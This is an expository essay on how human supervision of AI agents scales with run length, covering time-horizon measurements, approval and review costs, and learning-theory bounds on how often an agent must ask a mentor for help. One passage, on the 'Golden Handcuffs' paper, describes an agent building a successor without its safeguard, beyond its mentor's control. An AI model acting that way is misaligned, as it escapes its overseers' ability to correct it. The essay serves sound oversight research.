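# How Human Supervision Scales as AI Systems Run Longer

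## What supervisory attention is and how to measure its growth

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, calling other programs or sending messages. People now give agents assignments that take hours or days, often running several agents at once, and someone has to supervise the work. Supervisory attention is the time people spend watching, approving, answering, reviewing or correcting the system, measured in person-minutes. Its growth as agents work for longer matters because a company can buy more agent hours in an afternoon but can't add experienced staff that quickly.

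Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to replace the library that handles card payments throughout the shop's code. A skilled developer would need two working days, about 16 hours. The agent needs four hours and 480 steps, where a step is one action such as editing a file or running a test. The time the engineer spends depends on how she supervises the job. To illustrate with made-up numbers, confirming every step at ten seconds each would take her 80 minutes, while only answering the agent's questions, say four at five minutes each, would take 20. Watching the screen throughout would take 240 minutes, and reading the finished change at the end might take 60. The same job could take between 20 minutes and four hours of her time, and these figures don't measure whether she catches the agent's mistakes.

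### Hours, steps and task length

Run length is how long a system works on one assignment, measured in hours of operation or in steps. The "two days" in the example is instead the task length, the time a skilled person would need, which measures how difficult the job is.

Hours and steps can also give different measures of a run's length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, mentions a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version of the same model. An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, which shortens the clock time without reducing the amount of work. Speed and parallel work affect step counts less, but steps vary in size. One step may correct a typo, and the next may start a program that runs all night.

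Much of the confusion between task length and running time comes from one famous chart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the standard version as

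log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the AI's results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For an 80% chance the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β = 0.7, a value picked only to give a round answer, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. The AI's own running time appears nowhere in the formula.

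METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, though it is commonly misread that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, while in practice only one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

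The horizon has grown very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced it, put leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, the update's main result is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

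The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, as Faisal notes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new figures contain an error of that size, an estimated horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

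There is also a dispute about how far the horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real assignments are often neither. The multiples are rougher than they look because they depend on a conversion between two different capability scales. For a supervisor, the size of the gap matters less than the fact that the extrapolated horizons are longer than the internal ones. A manager who reads "one work week" as permission to leave an agent unsupervised for a week has mistaken task difficulty for running time, and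 has probably also overrated the agent's reliability on messy work.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. METR's page gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This clustering helps a supervisor who can guess which tasks the agent will consistently fail, but it also makes a second attempt at a failed task less likely to succeed.

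### Counting the minutes

Attention share is supervisory attention divided by the hours the system works. The engineer who answers four questions spends 20 minutes on a four-hour run, a share of about 8%. The hours should exclude time the agent spends idle while waiting for a reply, since otherwise a supervisor could lower her attention share by replying more slowly. Time she spends writing the assignment doesn't count as supervision, though a careful assignment may well reduce the supervision needed.

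The share can still mislead when the agent's speed changes. If the fast mode cut the whole run from four hours to 96 minutes, the same 20 minutes of answers would rise from 8% to 21% of the run, even though the supervision had not changed. It is safer to report the minutes of supervision along with the share, and the agent's steps along with the hours it ran.

Supervision takes four basic forms, and they spend attention at different moments.

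When every action needs approval, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one specific action, and waits for a person to respond. The person has to spend attention on every step, whether or not anything is wrong. Claude Code works this way unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic remarks that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. At ten seconds a prompt, 480 steps take 80 minutes and 4,800 take more than 13 hours.

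An agent that gets help on request uses human attention only when it sends a query, which is a request for an answer, a demonstration or a decision. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is one stretch of work between human inputs). The largest group of stops, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches; 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Most of these are routine exchanges in shared work. The weakness of relying on queries is that an agent that is wrong but confident doesn't send one, so it uses no attention and gets no correction. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

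Watching a run live takes a minute of attention for every minute of the run, at least if the person really watches, but it lets her intervene while a mistake is still under way. When Claude Code users interrupted the agent, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Review afterwards happens all at once, when the agent has finished, and the amount needed depends on how much the agent produced and how hard the result is to check. Better models still need it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Software is easier to review than most work because a person can run the code and see whether it works.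 In law, medicine or finance, as Anthropic points out, checking an answer may take considerable effort, and sometimes the same expertise as producing it.

Minutes alone are a poor measure of protection, so two more quantities are necessary. Coverage is the fraction of the system's actions or outputs that a reviewer examines. The detection rate is the fraction of the harmful or wrong actions she examines that she stops. Suppose the engineer reads a quarter of the finished change and catches 80% of the faults in what she reads. If the faults are spread evenly, she stops 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of them. She can do better by choosing the quarter that handles refunds. Coverage is easy to calculate from a log, but an engineer who approves all 480 steps by reflex would be logged as having full coverage despite a detection rate near zero. The detection rate is much harder to measure because somebody has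 to know about the faults that got through, usually by planting some.

### Three ways attention can grow

Suppose a one-hour run needs 12 minutes of supervision. The table shows how much supervision ten-hour and hundred-hour runs would need under three growth patterns, with the attention share in brackets. The middle row uses the square root as one example of sublinear growth, in which supervision grows more slowly than run length, so the attention share falls towards zero.

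| Growth pattern | 1-hour run | 10-hour run | 100-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per task | 12 min (20%) | 12 min (2%) | 12 min (0.2%) |
| Sublinear (square root) | 12 min (20%) | 38 min (6.3%) | 120 min (2%) |
| Proportional to run length | 12 min (20%) | 120 min (20%) | 1,200 min (20%) |

The patterns are indistinguishable at one hour. At a hundred hours they differ by a factor of 100, and the one in the bottom row takes up half of a person's working week.

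The attention needed to approve every action grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the attention needed to watch live grows in proportion to the hours. Review takes a fixed amount of attention only if the material stays the same size, such as a one-page summary or a set of test results. A reviewer who reads all the code will have more to read after a longer run. Help on request could follow any of the rows, depending on whether the agent keeps meeting situations that earlier answers don't cover. The bottom row is a concern in general because, if the hazard rate (the chance of an error per hour, given none so far) stays constant, a run ten times as long will produce roughly ten times as many errors to find.

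One way to measure growth is to assume that attention A follows a power of run length T, so that A = cTᵏ, and estimate k from runs of different lengths. Attention is fixed if k is 0, proportional to run length if k is 1, and sublinear if k is in between. But estimates from a few short runs can be misleading. If supervision takes ten minutes per task plus two minutes per hour, it takes 12 minutes for a one-hour run, 30 for a ten-hour run and 210 for a hundred-hour run. Between one hour and ten, the estimate of k is 0.4, which suggests that attention grows more slowly than the square root of run length. Between ten and a hundred, it is 0.85. Attention never falls below 3.3% of run time, however long the run. A falling attention share is therefore weak evidence of sublinear growth unless the data include runs long enough for the hourly part to dominate.

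Measured growth in supervision also depends on how tasks are counted. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split them among many workers. Similarly, if a hundred independent one-hour jobs each need a fixed 12 minutes of supervision, they need 1,200 minutes in total. Logging them as a single 100-hour run would make supervision appear to grow in proportion to run length, when it is fixed per task.

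A fair comparison also has to hold protection constant, because attention falls when an agent improves but also when its supervisor gets bored. A drop in minutes can't be distinguished from neglect unless coverage and detection rate stay the same, or the share of errors that reach the outside world does. The users also differ between runs. Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise differently from beginners regardless of the task.

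### Attention per run and the total

An organisation's total supervisory attention is the attention per run multiplied by the number of runs, and the two factors can move in opposite directions. If better agents cut the engineer's time from 60 minutes a run to 20, and she responds by starting 20 runs a day instead of four, her daily total rises from 240 minutes to 400.

This may be happening now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, with total usage rising rapidly, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure includes writing instructions and other work as well as supervision, and it covers any number of runs, so it can't show whether attention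 per run is rising or falling. It does show that long autonomous runs and heavy human involvement can coexist.

### Autonomy and risk

How much checking a run needs depends on its length, the agent's autonomy, and the risk involved. Autonomy here means how much the agent decides for itself. The more it decides, the more choices somebody may want to review. Risk depends on how severe the harm would be if one of those choices were wrong, and whether anyone could undo it.

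*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, and counts both the agent's impact and the oversight it gets as attributes of autonomy. That may suit a single rating for a product, but it is awkward for deciding how much oversight an agent needs, because the score already includes oversight.

Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software, for autonomy and risk on separate scales from 1 to 10, and then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine monitoring of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The ratings are a model's judgment, so they are useful for comparing actions but of little use as absolute values, and some of the riskiest actions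 were probably tests. Still, they suggest that autonomy is a poor proxy for risk. A supervisor can let the system monitor run for weeks with occasional checks, but needs to check each request for medical records even though the agent decides almost nothing.

Whether an action can be undone mostly determines when it should be checked. Review afterwards may be enough for a reversible action, but an irreversible one has to be checked first. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example. At that rate, about four of the 480 steps in the payment job would need approval in advance. At a minute each, the engineer would spend about four minutes on prompts instead of 80, provided the right four steps were identified. Her agent's edit to the refund rules is easy to reverse while it sits in a test copy of the shop, but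 much harder once the live shop has paid the wrong refunds to a few thousand customers.

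## How often a learning system must ask for help: mathematical bounds

When an agent gets help on request, the human time it uses depends on how often it asks, which depends on how many later questions each answer settles. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how much information a program needs to learn, the number of questions a learner must ask to reach a given accuracy is called query complexity. Depending on the assumptions, this number ranges from a couple of dozen questions in a million steps to a question at almost every step.

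### Finding a limit by asking

Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which pays refunds. The manager wants to approve large refunds herself but has never written down what counts as large. The limit is between $0 and $1,000, and the agent has to find it to within a dollar, which is a fraction ε = 0.001 of the range.

If the agent only sees the manager's rulings on refunds as they arrive, it needs on the order of 1/ε rulings, here about a thousand. Each ruling shows only whether the limit is above or below some random amount, so the agent can't locate the limit precisely until it has seen rulings on two amounts close to it, one on each side. If the agent can choose the amounts, it asks about $500, then about $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, here ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

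*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) uses the example of finding a cutoff on a line to introduce active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples a person labels. Choosing examples is useful because labelling can take a lot of work. Zhu cites ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million pictures took 48,940 annotators more than two years to label. Binary search also works on a set of past cases. According to Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011), it lets a learner get as much from about log₂(m) + 1 labels as it would from all m, so a person would need to rule on about 11 of a thousand past refunds.

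An agent at work can rarely choose which refund comes next, only whether to ask about the current one. This setting is known as selective sampling, and it keeps most of the saving in questions. The agent remembers the largest amount the manager has approved and the smallest she has held back, and asks only when a new refund falls between the two. Each answer narrows that gap. If amounts are spread evenly over the range and the true limit is $500, the agent should expect to ask about 14 questions in the first thousand refunds and 27 in the first million, and it never gets a refund wrong. This is about as favourable as sublinear growth gets, since a thousand times as much work only roughly doubles the supervision.

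### When the answers are unreliable

That calculation assumes the manager is perfectly consistent. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random, the agent can ask about several similar amounts and go with the majority, which multiplies the number of questions by a modest factor. The problem is much worse if her answers become less reliable near the limit, because all the useful questions are about amounts close to it.

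*An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) gives a bound on the number of queries needed for search on a line. The bound depends on a number κ, which describes how reliable the answers remain near the limit. At κ = 1, the answers stay better than a coin toss by a fixed margin right up to the limit, and the number of queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Above 1, the answers become closer to coin tosses as the amounts approach the limit, and the number of queries grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power 2(κ − 1). For the refund agent, ignoring constants, κ = 1.5 requires the thousand rulings that active learning was supposed to avoid, and κ = 2 requires a million.

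Errors may also follow no pattern. Let η be the share of cases that even the best available rule gets wrong, and let ε now be the extra error the learner may add. Any learner then needs at least on the order of dη²/ε² queries, where d measures how complicated the family of candidate rules is and equals 1 for a single limit. This lower bound appears in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023). If the manager contradicts her own best-fitting limit in 5% of cases, keeping the extra error to 0.1% requires about 2,500 queries. The logarithmic saving holds only while ε is well above η, so it disappears when the agent aims for an extra error far below its supervisor's rate of inconsistency.

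Letting the learner choose its questions still helps a little. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that the main term in the number of queries is always smaller for active learning than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule. If that error rate is 5%, active learning needs roughly 2,500 queries and passive learning 50,000. Zhu restores the exponential saving without assuming low noise by letting the learner decline cases that are too close to call, with a controlled penalty for doing so. A supervised agent that declines a case usually escalates it to a person, so some of the human attention saved in training is needed later, while the agent works.

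### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong decision on one refund doesn't change the next, but during a long run the agent's own actions determine what it faces later. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies what happens when a program learns this kind of task by copying an expert's demonstrations.

Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in situations the expert would have reached. After its first wrong action, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered. The demonstrations don't cover that situation, so the copy may keep making mistakes until the end. An error can begin at any of the T steps with probability ε and can cause mistakes on up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as εT².

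Ross and colleagues point out that nobody can improve this bound in general, and cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Once it is wrong it stays wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

With ε at 0.1%, this comes to 1.1 mistakes in 48 steps and 86 in 480 steps. A run ten times as long produces 75 times as many mistakes, compared with ten times as many under the constant hazard rate of the previous section.

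Their remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on demonstrations and then performs the task itself. The expert records the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these corrections to its data, retrains and repeats the process. Over the rounds, the data come to cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. If the learner then errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to T. With u = 1, the 480-step run averages half a mistake.

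In basic DAgger, the expert must label every step the learner takes in every round, and the guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly as uT. With u = 1, T = 480 and the constants ignored, that is 480 rounds of 480 labels, or 230,400 labels. At ten seconds each, they would take 640 hours. The expert does this work only once, during training, and the finished program then runs without her. But basic DAgger is a poor way to save human attention, because it reduces errors by using more supervision.

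*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari et al., 2023) presents a later algorithm that aims to ask for less help. It predicts the expert's action and queries the expert only when the prediction is too uncertain, and it tolerates an expert who sometimes answers wrongly. The number of queries depends on the eluder dimension of the models the learner considers, which is roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which every new answer could still be a surprise. It also depends on how often the best policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) reaches states where the right action beats the alternatives by only a small margin. A long run can therefore need few queries if these close calls are rare, but if they occur at a steady rate, the number of queries grows with the length of the run.

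*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Foster, Block and Misra, argues that the advantage of interactive correction over copying is smaller than the εT² bound suggests. If the learner can represent the expert's policy and trains on complete demonstrations with a suitable measure of error, copying alone can achieve a total error that grows linearly with T. On this view, Ross and colleagues' bound is correct but should not hold ε fixed, because more or longer demonstrations also lower ε.

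Neither side of that dispute deals with irreparable mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T, in which case uTε is no better than εT². Deleting a customer database is that kind of mistake, since an expert who takes over a second later can't restore it. DAgger also relies on letting the learner make mistakes in order to collect corrections.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

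Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) start from this case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash as well as larger disasters. At each of T steps, an agent sees an input, then either acts or queries a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor. The mentor responds by showing the action she would take.

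Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. This is one minus the hazard rate from the previous section. The agent's objective is the product of the payoffs, because that is the probability of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

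The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice it can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero, which would allow any number of disasters as long as they were rare enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. They also require the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the rate of asking goes to zero.

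The agent can learn about a new input from an old one only if the two are related. The paper therefore assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent reuses the mentor's action on a similar input, the payoff lost is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if the mentor safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the agent can probably also ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

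A simple example shows why this isn't enough. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, the agent has two possible actions, and the range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which action is right. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f). The agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another, so in any section where it has never asked, it has to guess and will be wrong about half the time.

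With Q queries in T steps, Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections, f, to the square root of QT, which is more than the queries can cover but fewer than the number of steps. Summing over the steps gives a regret of about LT/(8f). For example, with L = 1, a million steps and a thousand queries, there are about 31,600 sections and the regret is about 4, so the agent has a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 100% for the mentor. If the number of queries keeps growing as the square root of run length, the agent's chance at a trillion steps is e⁻¹²⁵.

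The general theorem is that any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the run has unbounded regret in the worst case, however it schedules those queries. In that worst case, its probability of causing a catastrophe also approaches 1, even if the mentor would never cause one. The construction is artificial, though, and depends on a mentor whose judgment gets more complex without limit as the run gets longer, whereas few managers have policies with even tens of thousands of independent exceptions.

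### How much asking is enough

The positive result excludes that kind of mentor by assuming that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this family has limited complexity in one of two technical senses.

One sense is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a policy matching each possible pattern of yes and no. For the refund limit it is 1, because no limit could hold back the smaller of two amounts and let the larger through. This version of the result also requires the inputs to be "σ-smooth", meaning that no region of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under an even spread. The alternative is a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement under which the result holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs one by one. A simple limit on a line does not meet this requirement.

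The algorithm keeps a weighted pool of candidate policies and uses it to propose an action at each step. It sends a query for either of two reasons:

- With a fixed probability at every step, it makes a spot check, and lowers the weight of the candidates that disagree with the mentor.
- It asks whenever the present input is too far from every stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action.

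The spot checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous any one of them can be.

With the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose, and for two possible actions, the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ( (d/σ) log T + E[diamⁿ] )

and the expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σμ₀) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

Here n is the number of dimensions (how many numbers it takes to describe an input), d is the complexity of the policy family, and diam is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run. E denotes an average over the randomness, and μ₀ is the lowest payoff the mentor's own actions ever get. Both bounds omit constant factors. As T grows, the regret and the rate of asking both go to zero, which was the paper's goal.

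The exponent on T is close to 1, so the query bound grows almost in proportion to T. This table gives only the first factor of the bound, with the share of steps in brackets.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 316 (32%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 2 | 0.900 | 501 (50%) | 251,000 (25%) |
| 10 | 0.976 | 848 (85%) | 720,000 (72%) |
| 100 | 0.998 | 983 (98%) | 966,000 (97%) |

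These figures leave out the bracket. If d, σ and diam are all 1, including it gives more queries than steps in every cell, so the formula sets no useful limit at these lengths. A more detailed version in the same paper, which adds up three terms, is tighter. With every unknown constant set to 1, it limits queries in one dimension to about 490 for a thousand steps and 111,000 for a million. The corresponding regret bounds guarantee the agent at least 50% of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the shorter run and 87% in the longer one. In ten dimensions, the detailed version's limit for a million steps is more than a million queries.

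These are all upper bounds. They give a number of queries that is enough under the assumptions, but an easier problem may need far fewer, as the refund agent's 27 questions show. The bounds also give little assurance that the attention share will be small. The first factor falls to 1% of steps only after a trillion steps in one dimension, and after 10⁸⁴ steps in ten.

The rate of asking goes to zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. The designer sets a lower probability of a spot check for a longer run, and that probability stays the same from the first step to the last. For a million steps in one dimension, it is 10%. Questions prompted by unfamiliar inputs should become rarer during a run, but spot checks will not. A standard technique removes the need to know T in advance by restarting the algorithm with a larger planned length each time.

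### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

The first paper ended with the question of whether an agent could learn to be useful as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answer yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their setting, unlike the first paper's, the agent's actions determine which situations it faces later, it cannot recover from some of those situations, and it is supposed to earn reward.

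They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot try both. Some earlier definitions of regret would assign no regret to an agent that picked the bad action, because it then did as well as anyone could from there. The follow-up instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and chooses her own actions, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the first step accumulates regret at every step afterwards.

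The main theorem bounds the queries and the total lost reward by the same power of run length, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), multiplied by factors similar to those in the first paper. Lost reward therefore still accumulates, but the loss per step goes to zero. The exponent is lower than before, so in one dimension the leading factor falls to 178 queries for a thousand steps and about 31,600 for a million, or 3.2% of steps. In ten dimensions it is still 731 and 534,000. The query rate given by this factor now reaches 1% at 100 million steps in one dimension, which would take 95 years at the pace of the payment job in the previous section, one step every 30 seconds.

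Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of queries needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Asking at every tenth of the range in each dimension takes about 10 queries on a line, 100 on a square and ten billion in ten dimensions.

They also suggest that an initial set of data could considerably reduce the number of queries, since their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Today's agents have already learned from an enormous amount of text and code before they receive an assignment. The bounds therefore probably overstate how often such agents need to ask, but no theorem here establishes by how much.

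*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers one extreme, in which the number of questions doesn't grow with run length. The teacher's answers follow a fixed rule with r unknown components that combine linearly, so at most r answers determine all the others. In the paper's example, the learner asks about inputs 3 and 5 and can then work out the answer for input 6. A protocol that detects this asks about input 1 instead of 6, and after that it needs no teacher. This corresponds to a fixed amount of supervision per task, but it requires a rule with that exact structure and a teacher who makes no mistakes.

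*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead covers very general environments. Its agent explores under a mentor's guidance, and an internal trigger hands control to a mentor when things go unexpectedly badly. This generality makes the agent uncomputable, meaning that no program could run it exactly. The paper also warns that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and that a mentor who overrides the original could be powerless to stop the successor. The query bounds do not account for this problem.

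### The assumptions in a long deployment

A long deployment puts pressure on nearly every assumption behind these results.

Inputs tend to spread out over a long deployment. A shop adds products, countries and payment methods, so the refund requests in its third year don't look like those in its first month. In the first paper's detailed bound, the term for unfamiliar inputs grows with both the length of the run and diamⁿ. With one-dimensional inputs, if one run is a thousand times as long as another and its inputs are spread ten times as widely, that term is a thousand times as large, and the bound no longer guarantees that requests for help grow more slowly than the run. The same increase takes only a doubling of the spread in two dimensions, and a widening of about 3% in ten. The algorithm would still be safe in such a deployment because it would keep asking for help, but it wouldn't become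 self-sufficient.

A change in the mentor's policy is more dangerous. The theory assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. If the manager lowers the refund limit in March, a $400 refund still looks familiar, so the distance rule gives the agent no reason to ask. A spot check may eventually reveal the change, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the mentor no longer follows a single policy from the family.

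The positive result also depends on recognising novelty. The agent doesn't need to know L, or how to describe inputs so that similar ones are close together, but it does need a correct distance to the nearest stored example. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. They also prove that the result fails without local generalization, even when the family of policies is simple and the inputs are smooth. The distance could be wrong if, for example, an agent handling refunds looks only at the number. It would treat 900 yen and 900 dollars as the same input, and if the manager had approved the first, it would pay the second without asking.

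Some experimental evidence suggests that imperfect detection still helps. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several ways of deciding when to ask for help in a video game called CoinRun. Agents trained in this game are known to learn the wrong goal, such as running to the end of the level because the coin was always there during training. Asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations consistently improved results. A game is a mild test, however, and an agent that has learned to ignore the coin may not treat a moved coin as unfamiliar, so it may not ask for help when it needs it.

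The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't guarantee safety if the mentor is unsafe. If each of her actions has a payoff of 0.999, her chance of surviving a thousand steps is 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, perhaps nobody should deploy the system. They allow the mentor's policy to be imperfect, but assume that she doesn't start answering the same question differently as she tires. A person faced with 100,000 queries will tire, and a single careless answer can do lasting damage, because the algorithm stores it and treats the same action as safe for every similar input. Extra queries to guard against this would tire her further.

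These bounds all count queries, not the time spent answering them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* states explicitly that its theorem limits calls to the teacher, not the time anything takes. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers by looking at the current input, and a query counts the same at step 10 as at step 900,000. But on the third day of a real run, the mentor may need to find out what the agent has already changed, and why, before she can give a sensible answer.

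A modest increase in the time per answer can use up the saving. In the one-dimensional case of the first paper, the leading factor gives the million-step run 316 times as many queries as the thousand-step run. If each answer also takes a little over three times as long, say 16 minutes instead of five, total human time grows a thousandfold, as does the number of steps, so the attention share doesn't fall.

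## When a check is worth its cost: models of inspection, auditing and span of control

A supervisor who doesn't want to rely on an agent's questions has to decide when to check its work. Checking too often wastes her time, but if she checks too rarely, the agent may build hours of work on a mistake. How often she should check depends on how often errors occur, how much harm they do and how long a check takes.

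### Whether errors occur at a constant rate

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate, λ, is constant. The agent's chance of getting through t hours without an error is then e^(−λt), which halves every ln 2/λ hours, the agent's half-life. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that this curve fits METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve does, with one fitted number instead of two. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and the agent has to get them all right.

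The hours in this model are the hours a person would need to do the work. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would fail about once every 58 of these hours. If it works four times as fast as a person, like the agent in the payment job, it would fail about once every 14 hours of running time.

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8/ln 0.5 is 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 80% horizons at only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones. Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data replaced his curve with a Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents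 and 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve matters little near 50% reliability but a lot at high reliability. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard and about two minutes under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives different values again. Nguyen and Fithian also found a departure from a constant hazard, in that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a person two minutes.

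A falling curve may also come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent makes one error per 20 hours on half of its tasks and one error per hour on the other half. The average hazard rate across tasks still free of errors starts at 0.53 per hour and drops to 0.10 after three hours because most of the difficult tasks have failed by then, even though the rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves METR fits to most models are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

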